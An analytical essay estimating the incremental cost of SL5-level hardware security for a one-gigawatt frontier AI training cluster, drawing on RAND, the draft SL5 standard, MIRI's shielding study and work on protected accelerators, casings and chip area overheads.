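# The Cost of Hardware Security for Frontier AI Training

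## What is protected, how, and what counts as a cost

Hardware security for AI training is protection built into chips, enclosures, cables and buildings, as well as software, to stop anyone from copying a model during training. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable of their time, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train on sites that cost tens of billions of dollars. A company would need special chips, casings that react to tampering, shielded rooms and suppliers it has reason to trust to protect such a site against the best intelligence services.

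If this protection added a few billion dollars, it would be a heavy but ordinary business expense for a company already spending tens of billions. Hundreds of billions could be prohibitive, meaning that no available payer could afford it. These amounts differ a hundredfold, so even a rough estimate can distinguish between them, provided it is clear what the protection includes and which expenses count toward it.

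### The cluster and its weights

A training cluster is a large number of accelerators, with their servers, network, building and power, that work together to train one model. An accelerator is a chip, such as a GPU or TPU, that does the arithmetic. Accelerators exchange data constantly during training, so engineers pack them close together. A standard NVIDIA cabinet holds 72 of them, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a one-gigawatt site draws about as much electricity as a million American homes.

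Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation whose study of weight theft supplied much of the field's vocabulary, focused on weights because producing them takes computing power, data and improvements in method, all of which are hard to obtain. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the weights avoids that expense and pays only to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The developer also can't monitor or limit how the thief uses the model.

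Frontier models have become more valuable targets since then. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites projections that training a single late-2027 frontier model will cost one to three billion dollars. The size of a frontier model's weights helps the defender. They fill terabytes, so a thief needs time or bandwidth to get them out, whereas an engineer can memorise a description of the model's architecture.

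Software can do a good deal to protect against theft over the network by controlling which accounts may open a file, encrypting files on disk and logging every access. But these defences depend on the machine running the code its owner installed, and on nobody being able to reach its memory except through that code. Someone with physical access to the machine can break both conditions. Ordinary training arithmetic needs unencrypted numbers, so the weights are readable inside the accelerators throughout a training run. An intruder or a bribed technician can tap the cable between two accelerators, attach a probe to a circuit board, replace a component with a modified one, or install altered firmware that starts before the operating system. The operating system would not detect the tampering, because all its information about the hardware comes from the hardware itself.

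Some attacks do not require opening a case. Electronic equipment gives off electromagnetic signals and causes small fluctuations on its power line, and an attacker close enough can sometimes recover secrets from them. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights includes this kind of eavesdropping, along with hidden portable devices, the defeat of physical hardware protection, armed break-in and military takeover. One tool RAND mentions, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, costs $180. RAND concludes that when a system faces state attackers, the defender can no longer trust software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and must build the critical safeguards into hardware.

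Hardware security will not stop a bribed employee from misusing legitimate access, and it will not detect poisoned training data. RAND stresses that spending on defenses against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. The cost of keeping a model safe therefore also includes staff vetting and software review.

### The attacker

The security hardware a cluster needs depends on which attackers it has to keep out. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, and SL2 professional hackers looking for an easy target. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state groups. The two levels that matter most for a cost estimate are SL3, which roughly matches strict commercial practice, and SL5.

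A system at SL3 can probably stop cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists and disgruntled employees. RAND's benchmark for SL3 consists largely of known good practice, applied strictly, and very little of it requires a new kind of chip. The company keeps the weights in a few central places on dedicated devices, and authorised staff work with them through an interface that makes copying difficult. Guards or locks protect the data centre at all times, staff sweep it for unauthorised devices, and an attacker would have to get through two independent layers of security to reach the weights.

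Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of the scale, is protection that could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND's benchmark adds a completely isolated network for stored weights, formal verification (mathematical proof of correct design) for key hardware components, strict limits on who may supply the hardware, and eight independent layers of security. In 2024 RAND judged that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that the full set of measures would probably require help from the national security community. The experts it interviewed disagreed most sharply about this end of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state operation. A cost estimate for SL5 therefore covers a list of measures whose effectiveness is disputed.

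*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) begins to turn RAND's outline into requirements that a builder could follow. It is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026) from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies and data-centre operators. It describes the attacker more concretely than RAND does. Defenders should expect an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades. The standard is mainly intended for a company close to automating AI research, whose models would be worth more to a rival state than any product.

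The attacker's $1 billion is not a ceiling on sensible defence spending. How much the defender should be willing to spend depends on the losses a theft would cause, which can be much larger than what the thief spends. States build tools once and use them many times, as RAND points out, so one more operation costs far less than the capability behind it. The defender also has to secure every route, because a single unsecured one is enough for the attacker.

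### The features to price

Six hardware features follow from the draft's architecture, and each will appear on the bill.

- A root of trust is the part of a chip that holds its secret identity key and checks the first code that runs.
- Memory isolation lets an accelerator block the host computer, and anyone who controls that computer, from reading its memory.
- Encrypted links scramble the data that passes between accelerators, so that a tap on the cable yields nothing readable.
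- A tamper-responsive enclosure is a casing that detects physical intrusion and erases the secrets inside.
- Shielded rooms stop equipment from leaking secrets through electromagnetic or power-line signals, a protection that goes by the name of TEMPEST.
- Vetted suppliers are manufacturers that the buyer has assessed, and whose parts it inspects and tests for counterfeiting and tampering.

A root of trust lets a chip perform remote attestation, which means giving a signed proof of what it is and what code it is running. A data owner can check that proof before sending anything. The data then arrives encrypted, is readable only inside the accelerator, and is encrypted again before the host can access it.

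Part of this is already sold as confidential computing, which processes data inside a hardware-isolated area that the host machine and its operator cannot read. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the strategic next step for protecting weights, but the commercial versions fall short of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Blackwell, a recent generation of NVIDIA accelerators, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area in the server's ordinary processor, when the accelerator should control them itself. Vendors also exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to withstand. The standard price of a chip includes some of the six features, but a buyer would have to pay to develop others.

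The draft reserves its strictest protection for the Weight Enclave, the isolated part of the network where systems can access the model weights, and this affects the total cost more than any other feature. If a company only had to store the weights safely, the enclave could be small and the cost would be trivial. But training needs direct access to the weights on every participating accelerator, so the enclave must contain the whole training cluster. Each enclave also has to fit in a single facility. The company therefore pays any per-chip or per-rack cost of protection across the entire cluster.

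### Five kinds of cost

Different security expenses grow at different rates as a cluster gets larger, so an estimate that lumps them together will be wrong for a cluster of another size.

One-off engineering covers the design, verification and testing of a new chip feature or enclosure. The vendor pays for this work once, so the cost per cluster depends on how many clusters share it. A hypothetical $1 billion development programme would add 2.5% to the cost of a single $40 billion cluster, or 0.25% to each of ten such clusters if they shared it equally.

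Per-chip costs are those that make each unit more expensive to produce, such as additional circuitry, a casing or a longer test. Their total rises in proportion to the number of chips. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, the chairman of the manufacturer Foxconn expects a one-gigawatt site with Vera Rubin, the NVIDIA generation after Blackwell, to hold up to 3,557 racks. At 72 accelerators per rack, that is up to about 256,000 accelerators. A security feature that added $1,000 to each would cost roughly $250 million for a full site.

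Lost training speed is a cost, even though it isn't invoiced. Encryption and checking take time, so the cluster trains less per day. This slowdown wastes a little of everything the company has bought, including the building and the network, so even a small loss of speed is a percentage of a very large sum.

Building and supply costs come from shielded construction, guards, controlled entrances, inspection of incoming parts and the higher prices manufacturers can charge when only a few are approved. Some of these costs are part of construction and others recur every year.

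Delay costs money even when it adds no spending. Hardware security features take years to develop, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that a company that misses a chip's design phase cannot influence the chip afterwards. A developer that waits for a protected chip or a shielded hall loses months of training, which matters when it is racing competitors. The Task Force proposes starting the slow items early, so that a company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

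Lost speed and delay overlap, so an estimator has to avoid counting both. The estimate should include the price of additional accelerators if a company buys enough to make up for the slowdown and finish training on time, or the delay if it buys none.

### Incremental and total cost

The cost of security is the incremental cost, meaning what a protected cluster costs beyond an unprotected one that does the same work. The overhead is this incremental cost as a percentage of the unprotected cluster's cost. The total cost of a secure cluster is a very poor measure of the cost of security, because most of that money would be spent on chips, networking and construction anyway.

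Requiring both clusters to do "the same work" can substantially change the measured cost of security. Suppose a company can build an ordinary cluster for $100 million, and a protected version with the same number of chips costs $106 million but trains 4% more slowly. To match the ordinary cluster, the company has to build a somewhat larger protected one. If cost rises in proportion to size, that cluster costs $106 million divided by 0.96, or about $110.4 million. The incremental cost is then about $10.4 million, an overhead of 10.4%. Comparing only the prices of the two equal-sized clusters would give $6 million and leave out about two-fifths of the cost.

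An estimate can also overstate the cost of SL5 by including security that the company would have paid for anyway. A data centre worth tens of billions will have fences, guards and cameras whether or not it aims at SL5, and commercial accelerators already come with some security features. The sensible baseline is the cluster that the company would otherwise have built.

### The reference cluster

Expressing an overhead in dollars requires a specific cluster to apply it to. A one-gigawatt site is a good standard because several analysts have estimated its cost and companies are building at that scale. A typical one needs $38 billion of upfront capital and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* breaks the capital down into $26 billion for servers and network and $12 billion for the facility, land and utility works.

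These numbers come from a model of a hypothetical site that a large American cloud company owns, fills with NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation GB200 servers and powers from the grid. Epoch AI puts the full yearly cost of ownership at $8.5 million per megawatt, or $8.5 billion for the gigawatt. Servers account for 60% of that, or $5.1 billion. Epoch converts a purchase price into a yearly cost by multiplying it by a capital recovery factor. The usual formula is r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where n is the equipment's lifetime in years and r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors expect. Epoch's factor for servers and network is 0.24, so the purchase price of the servers is $5.1 billion / 0.24, or about $21 billion. That leaves about $5 billion of the $26 billion for the network.

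The same factor can be used to compare recurring security costs with server purchases. Each dollar of servers costs 24 cents a year, so a guard force with a yearly budget of $24 million adds as much to annual costs as $100 million of additional servers.

Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a gigawatt at "approaching forty billion dollars". Their figure agrees with Epoch's $38 billion but is weak confirmation, because they rely on a consultancy and on Epoch's own data. *Financing the AI Buildout*, by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), provides better confirmation. It estimates $41 billion, with about two-thirds going to computing equipment and one-third to real estate and power, nearly the same division as Epoch's. Every worked example from here on uses $40 billion as the cost of the reference cluster, a round figure that lies between the two estimates and within the error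 of both. Epoch's breakdown, scaled to that total, is as follows.

| Part of the cluster | Epoch AI's model | Share | Reference cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, including the accelerators | about $21 billion | 56% | $22 billion |
| Network | about $5 billion | 12% | $5 billion |
| Building, land, power and cooling equipment | $12 billion | 32% | $13 billion |
| Total | $38 billion | 100% | $40 billion |

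The accelerators themselves cost somewhat less than $22 billion, since a server also contains ordinary processors and other parts. Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) reports a Bloomberg estimate for a gigawatt in Abilene, Texas, that helps break down the last $13 billion. It puts electrical infrastructure at 10% of the total cost and cooling at 5% to 6%. On the reference cluster, that would be about $4 billion and $2 billion, and the rest of the $13 billion goes to land, structure, fitting-out and reserves.

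Electricity is a running cost, so the $40 billion excludes it. Epoch's assumptions put it at about $0.6 billion a year (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, equipment running at 71% of capacity, and 14% more for cooling and losses). *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives an analyst's estimate of $1.3 billion a year, which uses 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and implies nearly full power all year. Both figures are small compared with the yearly cost of the servers.

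Other published figures for "a gigawatt" run from $30 billion to $55 billion. Much of the confusion is over whether the gigawatt refers to the computing equipment or the whole facility. Epoch's $38 billion figure is for a gigawatt of computing equipment. The whole facility typically needs 1.2 to 1.4 times as much power at peak, so a gigawatt measured at the site boundary supports fewer servers and costs about $30 billion. The reference cluster has a full gigawatt of computing equipment.

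Differences in hardware generation and date explain some of the remaining spread. In November 2025 Epoch AI still used $44 billion, and Foxconn's chairman expects up to $47 billion with Vera Rubin. Trade press estimates are higher. For example, BGR's *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* gives $45 billion to $55 billion for the largest builders, without explaining the source of that range. Bloomberg's Abilene scenario is the lowest, at about $30 billion.

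A 10% overhead costs billions of dollars whichever of these figures is used, from $3 billion for the cheapest gigawatt to $5.5 billion for the most expensive.

Each percentage point of overhead on the reference cluster costs $0.4 billion, so an overhead of 2.5% costs $1 billion and one of 25% costs $10 billion. A cost of $100 billion would require an overhead of 250%, meaning the protection would cost two and a half times as much as the cluster itself. With a more ordinary overhead, a cost that large would require a much more expensive cluster. At 20%, for example, an incremental cost of $200 billion implies an unprotected cluster costing $1 trillion. That is 25 times the cost of the reference cluster, at a time when the record for power capacity at a single site has been doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

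## What the published estimates cover

Few prices for SL5 protection have been published, and most documents that specify or recommend it include no cost estimate. The three closest figures are tens of billions of dollars for government-owned facilities, about $30 million for a research programme, and at most $150,000 for shielding eight racks of servers. The largest is more than 100,000 times the smallest because the three cover different things. Only the shielding figure is an incremental cost, and the shielding provides weaker protection than SL5.

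### Three amounts that pay for different things

The largest figure, "tens of billions in funding", comes from a 2025 proposal that Sella Nevo, a co-author of RAND's 2024 study, wrote for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Nevo wants the US government to develop SL5 as an option before anyone urgently needs it. The plan for buildings would start with a feasibility study and small pilot sites. The tens of billions would fund the last step, full-scale SL5 facilities that the government would own and run with private partners, much as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories.

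The proposal doesn't give the number or size of the facilities, and it shows no calculation. Nevo's figure is a total for whole facilities, which presumably includes the accelerators, so it doesn't show how much of the money would go to security. An unprotected gigawatt already costs about $40 billion, so a large AI site would cost roughly tens of billions even with no special protection. A $30 billion total could cover 700 megawatts of computing, which would cost $28 billion unprotected, plus $2 billion of security, or it could cover 500 megawatts plus $10 billion of security.

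It still indicates the project's scale, which is closer to one or two frontier training sites than to a national network of them. A proper estimate would have to come from the feasibility study, which Nevo wants to produce detailed construction requirements and examine whether existing sites could be converted. Nevo also asks the Department of Commerce to list alternative suppliers for AI hardware and compare their cost and performance, which would provide more of the information an estimate needs.

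The $30 million would pay for research. Another essay in the same IFP collection proposes a three-year programme to develop chips that can prove how their owners use them, for example that a model passed a safety test or that a training run stayed below an agreed size. Its main purpose is verification, but it would use much of the same hardware as weight protection. A second processor would encrypt and authenticate the data leaving the AI chip, and a tamper-responsive enclosure would disable the chip if someone tried to open it.

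The $30 million would pay for a prototype at level 5 or 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, meaning one that works in a realistic setting. Chip companies would then have to turn the prototype into a product, which involves work on power consumption, speed and maintenance, and the essay doesn't estimate the cost of that work or of manufacturing. The $30 million is less than 0.1% of the cost of the reference cluster, but it doesn't include the cost of producing protected chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists cost, the effect on operations and the time needed for large-scale development among the questions that researchers still have to investigate.

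The price for shielding is the only one with a calculation behind it. It comes from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a study by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. The study concerns a future AI treaty under which inspectors monitor the cables of another country's data centre and make sure that no data leaves by another route, such as radio signals or the power line. MIRI's example design puts a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks and adds power filters, radio jammers and sensors.

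MIRI estimates that these parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 per group of eight racks. At $4 million per rack, a group costs $32 million, so the parts would add about 0.1% to 0.5% to the price. If the same percentages held for the $22 billion of servers in the reference cluster, the parts would cost between $24 million and $103 million.

That is a tiny amount for a $40 billion project, but the estimate is rough. MIRI produced it after three weeks of research and labels it a work in progress. It also assumes mass production for data centres around the world. Power filters are probably the largest item, and manufacturers currently make most of them by hand, to order. MIRI got its lower figure by adding up the prices of a filter's main components and doubling the total to cover assembly and testing. A company that shielded a single cluster in the next few years would probably pay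 more per filter.

The estimate also leaves out guards and inspections, which could easily cost more than the parts. MIRI suggests taking ten racks apart to look for hidden components. At $4 million a rack, this puts $40 million of hardware at risk, more than the low estimate for shielding the entire reference cluster.

MIRI accepts that its design might leak a few kilobits per second, because blocking everything would be much more expensive. At five kilobits per second, a thief would need about 50 years to extract one terabyte of weights. But a typical 256-bit encryption key would leak in a twentieth of a second, and the thief could use it to read encrypted weights obtained some other way. The draft SL5 standard requires much stronger shielding for racks that process the weights. MIRI avoided that specification because it is difficult to meet when cooling air, heavy power cables and optical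 links all have to pass through the enclosure.

A company guarding its weights also needs stronger defences than a treaty does, because it loses if a thief succeeds even once. Imperfect defences can still deter a country from cheating on a treaty, since the country loses if inspectors catch it once. MIRI's figure is best treated as a minimum cost for the shielding in an SL5 cluster, and it can't be used to estimate the cost of the protected chips.

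### Standards and studies without prices

Estimates are scarce partly because engineers can't price a building or a chip until someone specifies it. In 2024 RAND wrote that adequate security would require investments "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be", but gave no figure. Its benchmark for SL5 was only an outline.

A year later, there was still no security standard specifically for AI data centres, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They consulted 21 experts and recommended that governments develop a standard in phases, starting with current good practice. Their executive summary contains no price for security, but in it they claim that building security in from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than adding it later. An estimate for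 a new site may therefore be too low for an existing one.

The draft SL5 standard of March 2026 supplies much of the missing specification, but Thiergart and colleagues put no prices on its requirements for facilities, accelerators and suppliers. The only dollar figure they give with the requirements is the attacker's budget. The draft also leaves some expensive choices to the company. The construction rules that apply depend on whether the company is worried only about theft or also about sabotage, and each company chooses its tamper protection after its own risk assessment. Two competent estimators could therefore reach quite different totals from the same standard.

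The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), in July 2026. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and identifies the threats that are new. It contains no prices. It also covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to separate work, so an estimate based on it would miss several of the costs that matter most at SL5.

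RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) comes closest to a buildable design. It describes purpose-built SL5 facilities for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. RAND's summary gives no cost. It recommends that interested organisations begin detailed design and prototyping, the stage when a project normally gets its first serious budget.

| Source | Amount | What it covers | Total or incremental | Training or inference | Derivation |
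|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, secure facilities | "tens of billions" | Whole government-owned SL5 sites | Total | Pilots for inference only; full-scale sites not specified | None shown |
| IFP, verification research | About $30 million over three years | A prototype, without production or deployment | One-off development cost | Both | No breakdown |
| MIRI | $35,000 to $150,000 per eight racks | Shielding, filters, jammers and sensors, without guards or inspections | Incremental | Both, but isolating training links costs extra | Sum of estimated part prices |
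| RAND, inference centres | None in the summary | Purpose-built SL5 sites | – | Inference | – |
| RAND, 2024 study | None attached to its call for investment | Protection of weights at five security levels | – | Both | – |
| Thiergart and colleagues | None for facilities, accelerators or suppliers | Draft SL5 requirements | – | Both | – |
| IAPS | None for security in the executive summary | Policy on AI data centre security | – | Both | – |
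| Guo and Tomlinson | None in the threat analysis | Computing environment only | – | Both | – |

### Why inference is a poor guide to training

RAND's 2024 study judged SL5 impossible at the time. RAND's 2026 report says that secure inference centres can use proven technologies and that construction could start today. But the 2026 design depends on restrictions that suit inference much better than training, so a secure training cluster may not simply be a larger version at a proportionally higher cost.

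The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. The software stays fixed, outside connections are limited, and few people can enter. RAND acknowledges that these constraints restrict where the design can be used, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

The most obvious difference between inference and training is size. According to MIRI, a modern rack has enough memory for more than two copies of even the largest frontier models. An operator can therefore secure a few racks for inference, put them into service and add more later as separate units. Training needs the whole cluster at once, so the operator has to secure every accelerator before a run begins.

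Traffic between accelerators also makes separation more expensive. A group of racks that only answers users' requests can exchange as little as a few gigabits per second with the rest of the data centre. A handful of converters at the boundary can receive each optical signal and send out a clean copy, which prevents anyone from hiding a second signal in the fibre. For pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, MIRI expects each group to need hundreds of high-performance converters. It estimates that they would cost a single-digit percentage of the price of the servers. Even 1% would be $320,000 per group, about twice MIRI's upper estimate for all the shielding parts, and $220 million across the reference cluster.

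A company could avoid most of this expense by drawing a single boundary around the whole training hall. It would then need few converters but have fewer internal barriers to stop a device hidden inside.

Keeping software fixed is also harder in training than in inference. An inference centre can run the same approved programs for long periods, whereas engineers often change training code to look for better methods or try to rescue a run that is going badly. The draft SL5 standard prohibits interactive programming inside the Weight Enclave and requires testing and a cryptographic signature for all code that enters it. These rules create extra work for an inference service whenever the operator updates the system, and could do so every day for a training team.

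Training also makes it harder than inference does to keep people out of the protected area. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run that lasts several weeks. A training operator has to keep spare machines running or make repairs quickly, and each repair brings people and new parts into the protected area. An inference operator can redirect requests to another rack and leave the broken one until the next scheduled visit.

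A finished model's weights don't change, so an operator can load them once and check them against a known digital fingerprint. During training, the weights change continually, and the system frequently saves copies so that it can resume after a failure. The storage for those copies also needs protection.

Training is easier to protect than inference in one respect, because a training cluster has no customers and can run without any connection to outside networks. An inference service has to send answers to users, and an attacker may try to hide stolen information in those answers. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) described it as an open question whether inference could continue at all at SL5. RAND's design suggests that it can, at least for a restricted group of users. The design makes progress on securing the boundary between a site and the outside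 world, but it doesn't show how much it would cost to protect the traffic inside a site with hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

Securing only inference would also leave the model exposed for months before it went into service. The pilot sites in Nevo's proposal would support inference but not pre-training. One of their uses would be to house, in an emergency, a model that turned out to be critical after training, when a thief might already have a copy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats frontier training sites as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place, including the algorithms and training data as well as the weights.

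### The claim of hundreds of billions

A limited search found no one who claims that hardware security for AI training would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The figure is therefore a possibility to test, not the result of a published calculation. However, several statements in the literature sound similar, and someone might easily combine them into such a claim.

IAPS uses the phrase "hundreds of billions" for the amount that American data centre operators plan to invest each year. Most of that money will go into AI data centres whether or not they are secure. A security overhead would apply to this spending.

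Thiergart also used the word "prohibitive" in her talk, saying that the extreme separation of information typical of US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Researchers who can't discuss their work with colleagues make slower progress, and she wanted the industry to find another way to deal with insiders. The costs she described come from restricting people, not from buying chips or enclosures, and she gave no dollar figure for them.

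An older discussion comes closer to a project on that scale. In 2022 Ladish and Heim argued in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* that protecting advanced AI from states would take an extraordinary effort. A reader replied that truly secure infrastructure would require an organisation to design, manufacture and operate its own hardware, write its own formally verified software, and ensure that no individual had full control of any machine. The reader called this "very costly", but neither the reader nor Ladish and Heim estimated the cost.

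Taken literally, that would mean building a private chip industry. This is much more ambitious than buying protected chips from an existing manufacturer, and is the most plausible way for the cost to reach hundreds of billions. Current plans for SL5 don't go that far. Thiergart said in her talk that there was no time to bring the supply chain onshore, so other safeguards would have to compensate. Nevo suggests that the government consider investing in domestic production of only the most critical components, and doesn't estimate the cost. Anyone who included new chip factories in an estimate would also have to decide how much of their cost to assign to a single training cluster, since the factories would supply many other customers.

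## The cost of protected chips

A developer that buys protected accelerators from an existing manufacturer pays for a change to the chip's design and for a casing that reacts to intrusion. The manufacturer changes the design once, all buyers share the cost, and the extra circuits take up little of the chip. The casings probably cost more, since every unit in the cluster needs one built, fitted and maintained. Repairs could cost more than either if nobody may open a sealed casing.

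### Inside a protected accelerator

Under the draft SL5 standard, the manufacturer embeds the root of trust's secret key in each accelerator at the factory, for example by setting microscopic fuses in a pattern unique to that chip. The accelerator keeps the key in dedicated storage that the host computer cannot read.

When the accelerator powers up, it accepts only firmware that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. Firmware is the low-level code that controls the rest of the chip. Thiergart and colleagues treat the signature check as essential because an attacker who can change the firmware can switch off memory isolation, attestation and encryption.

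The accelerator then uses its protected key for remote attestation. Accelerators that train a model together also check each other before they exchange data.

When the encrypted weights arrive, the accelerator has to remove the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting them. It also has to encrypt any data that must leave that memory before restoring the host's access. If these steps happened in the wrong order, the host could briefly copy readable weights. Even an administrator with full control of the host must not be able to override this sequence.

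The signature requirement also covers kernels, the small programs that carry out the individual operations of a training run. A compromised host could still leak data by running approved operations in an unusual order. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. The firmware can check that operations follow an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, the developer can merge operations into larger programs and verify that these don't leak data, alone or in combination. Merging needs no help from the chip vendor, but it gives the developer's engineers more work.

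These steps protect the weights against hostile software and tapped cables, but not against someone who can probe the chip. The draft therefore requires tamper protection wherever confidential data is in readable form, including the computing cores and the accelerator's memory. Protecting only the small area that holds the keys would be cheaper but wouldn't meet the requirement.

### What current chips leave out

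NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area in the server's ordinary processor, so an attacker who defeats that area may also get past the accelerator's protection. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that security is one of several conflicting priorities for designers of fast processors, and that researchers sometimes find serious flaws in these protected areas that an attacker can exploit without opening the machine.

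Vendors exclude physical attacks, so the buyer hasn't paid for protection against a technician who spends an hour alone with a server. Checking the start-up code doesn't fully solve this. According to Petrie and Aarne, a physical attack can make a chip without the right defences accept unsigned firmware.

Such attacks are getting easier. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that prices are falling for scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and for focused ion beam machines, which can alter a chip after manufacture. A protection that is expensive to defeat when a cluster opens may be less so a few years later.

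The Blackwell gap seems to come from the chip's design rather than a physical limit. Ascend-CC does not require the owner to trust the server's processor, which suggests that an accelerator can control its own memory. However, Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether accelerators that meet the SL5 requirements will be available in time.

### Three ways to add the missing protection

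*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed comparison of ways to close these gaps, though its proposal is meant to let countries prove to each other how they use AI chips. The design has the same two main parts as the chips in the $30 million research programme: a tamper-responsive casing and a second processor, called the guarantee processor, that encrypts data. A company guarding its weights would need the casing and the encryption but not the software that checks compliance with a treaty, so only part of the proposal's cost applies.

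Petrie and Aarne compare several routes to this design, three of which change the firmware or the hardware.

The least disruptive option is to change the firmware of processors that accelerators already contain. NVIDIA's chips reportedly have between 10 and 40 small general-purpose cores, some of which run a unit with access to everything in the chip. A firmware update adds no parts, so its cost per chip is close to zero. But only the manufacturer can sign the update, and it leaves every physical weakness of the hardware in place.

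A second route adds a security processor to finished machines. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for it, because traffic between servers has to pass through the card and recent models can already encrypt. Amazon already puts its own cards into NVIDIA's 72-accelerator cabinets, so replacing the card is practical. An added part may be easier for an attacker to disconnect than one inside the chip, unless a casing protects both. Traffic on the direct links between accelerators in the same cabinet also doesn't pass through the network card. The SL5 draft requires the accelerators to encrypt that traffic, so this route alone would fall short of SL5.

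The third route is to build the protection into a new chip. This gives the best security, because signals that never leave the chip are very hard for an attacker to change. But it requires the manufacturer's full cooperation, and it does not protect accelerators the company already owns.

| Route | Time | Security gained | Cost or chip area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware changes | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy | Runs only signed code, but keeps the physical weaknesses of existing chips | Engineering only, no new parts |
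| Added security processor | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy | Encrypts traffic between servers, but easier to disconnect and doesn't cover links inside a cabinet | $10 million to $100 million of research and development, plus a part for each server |
| New chip design | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips | Strongest, because critical signals stay inside the chip | About 0.5% of the chip for a generous set of security circuits |

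The estimated time for a new chip overstates how long a single company would have to wait. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in frontier training. Both periods matter for a treaty, because it has to cover everyone's chips. A company fitting out one new site needs only enough new chips for itself, so it would wait one to four years for the design work, plus production time. That may be no longer than the wait for an added processor.

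The research budget of $10 million to $100 million covers a working system built by an outside group, including the treaty software. Two of the projects Petrie and Aarne list are relevant to weight protection. They expect the casing to take 2 to 10 person-years and the security processor 12 to 44. At an assumed $500,000 per person-year, the two would cost $7 million to $27 million together. That would pay for a casing that shows evidence of tampering, which is easier to build than one that erases secrets. It would also pay for a processor design, which a manufacturer would still have to fit into its own product.

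### How much of the chip security takes up

Security circuits take up chip space that could otherwise be used for arithmetic. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a particularly heavy use of them, scattering thousands of small security blocks across an accelerator, and gives a figure for the space they would take. Each block would stop some essential function unless it had recently received a signed licence, so a thief couldn't run stolen chips for long.

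The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of each block. A compact version needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, a whole block has just under 40,000 transistors, and ten thousand blocks would have about 400 million. An NVIDIA H100, from the generation before Blackwell, has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would use about 0.5% of the chip's transistors.

A chip that protected weights would need far fewer signature checkers. Petrie repeats the checker thousands of times so that a thief who wants to use the chip has to disable most of the copies without damaging anything else. Repetition doesn't help in the same way against someone stealing weights, who only has to find one place to read them. The off-switch is also easier to secure because its main design stores no secret on the chip, while attestation depends on a secret key that an attacker could extract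 and use to impersonate the chip.

The 0.5% excludes the engines that encrypt traffic between accelerators. The size of those engines depends on how much data they handle. The figure is a generous allowance for everything else. Petrie and Aarne also arrive at about 0.5%, because they would like the guarantee processor to match one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip, mainly so that it can recheck the accelerator's calculations.

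If security circuits displaced 0.5% of the arithmetic on every chip, a company would need about 0.5% more servers to do the same work. That would add $110 million to the $22 billion cost of the reference cluster's servers. The actual cost is probably lower, since a designer can put some of the circuits where they don't displace anything useful.

### Casings that erase secrets

The word "tamper-proof" covers products of very different strength. A tamper-evident casing shows that someone has opened it. This helps a treaty inspector who can respond to cheating later, but a company that discovers a broken seal may already have lost its weights. To protect weights, a casing has to detect an intrusion while it's happening and immediately erase the keys and data.

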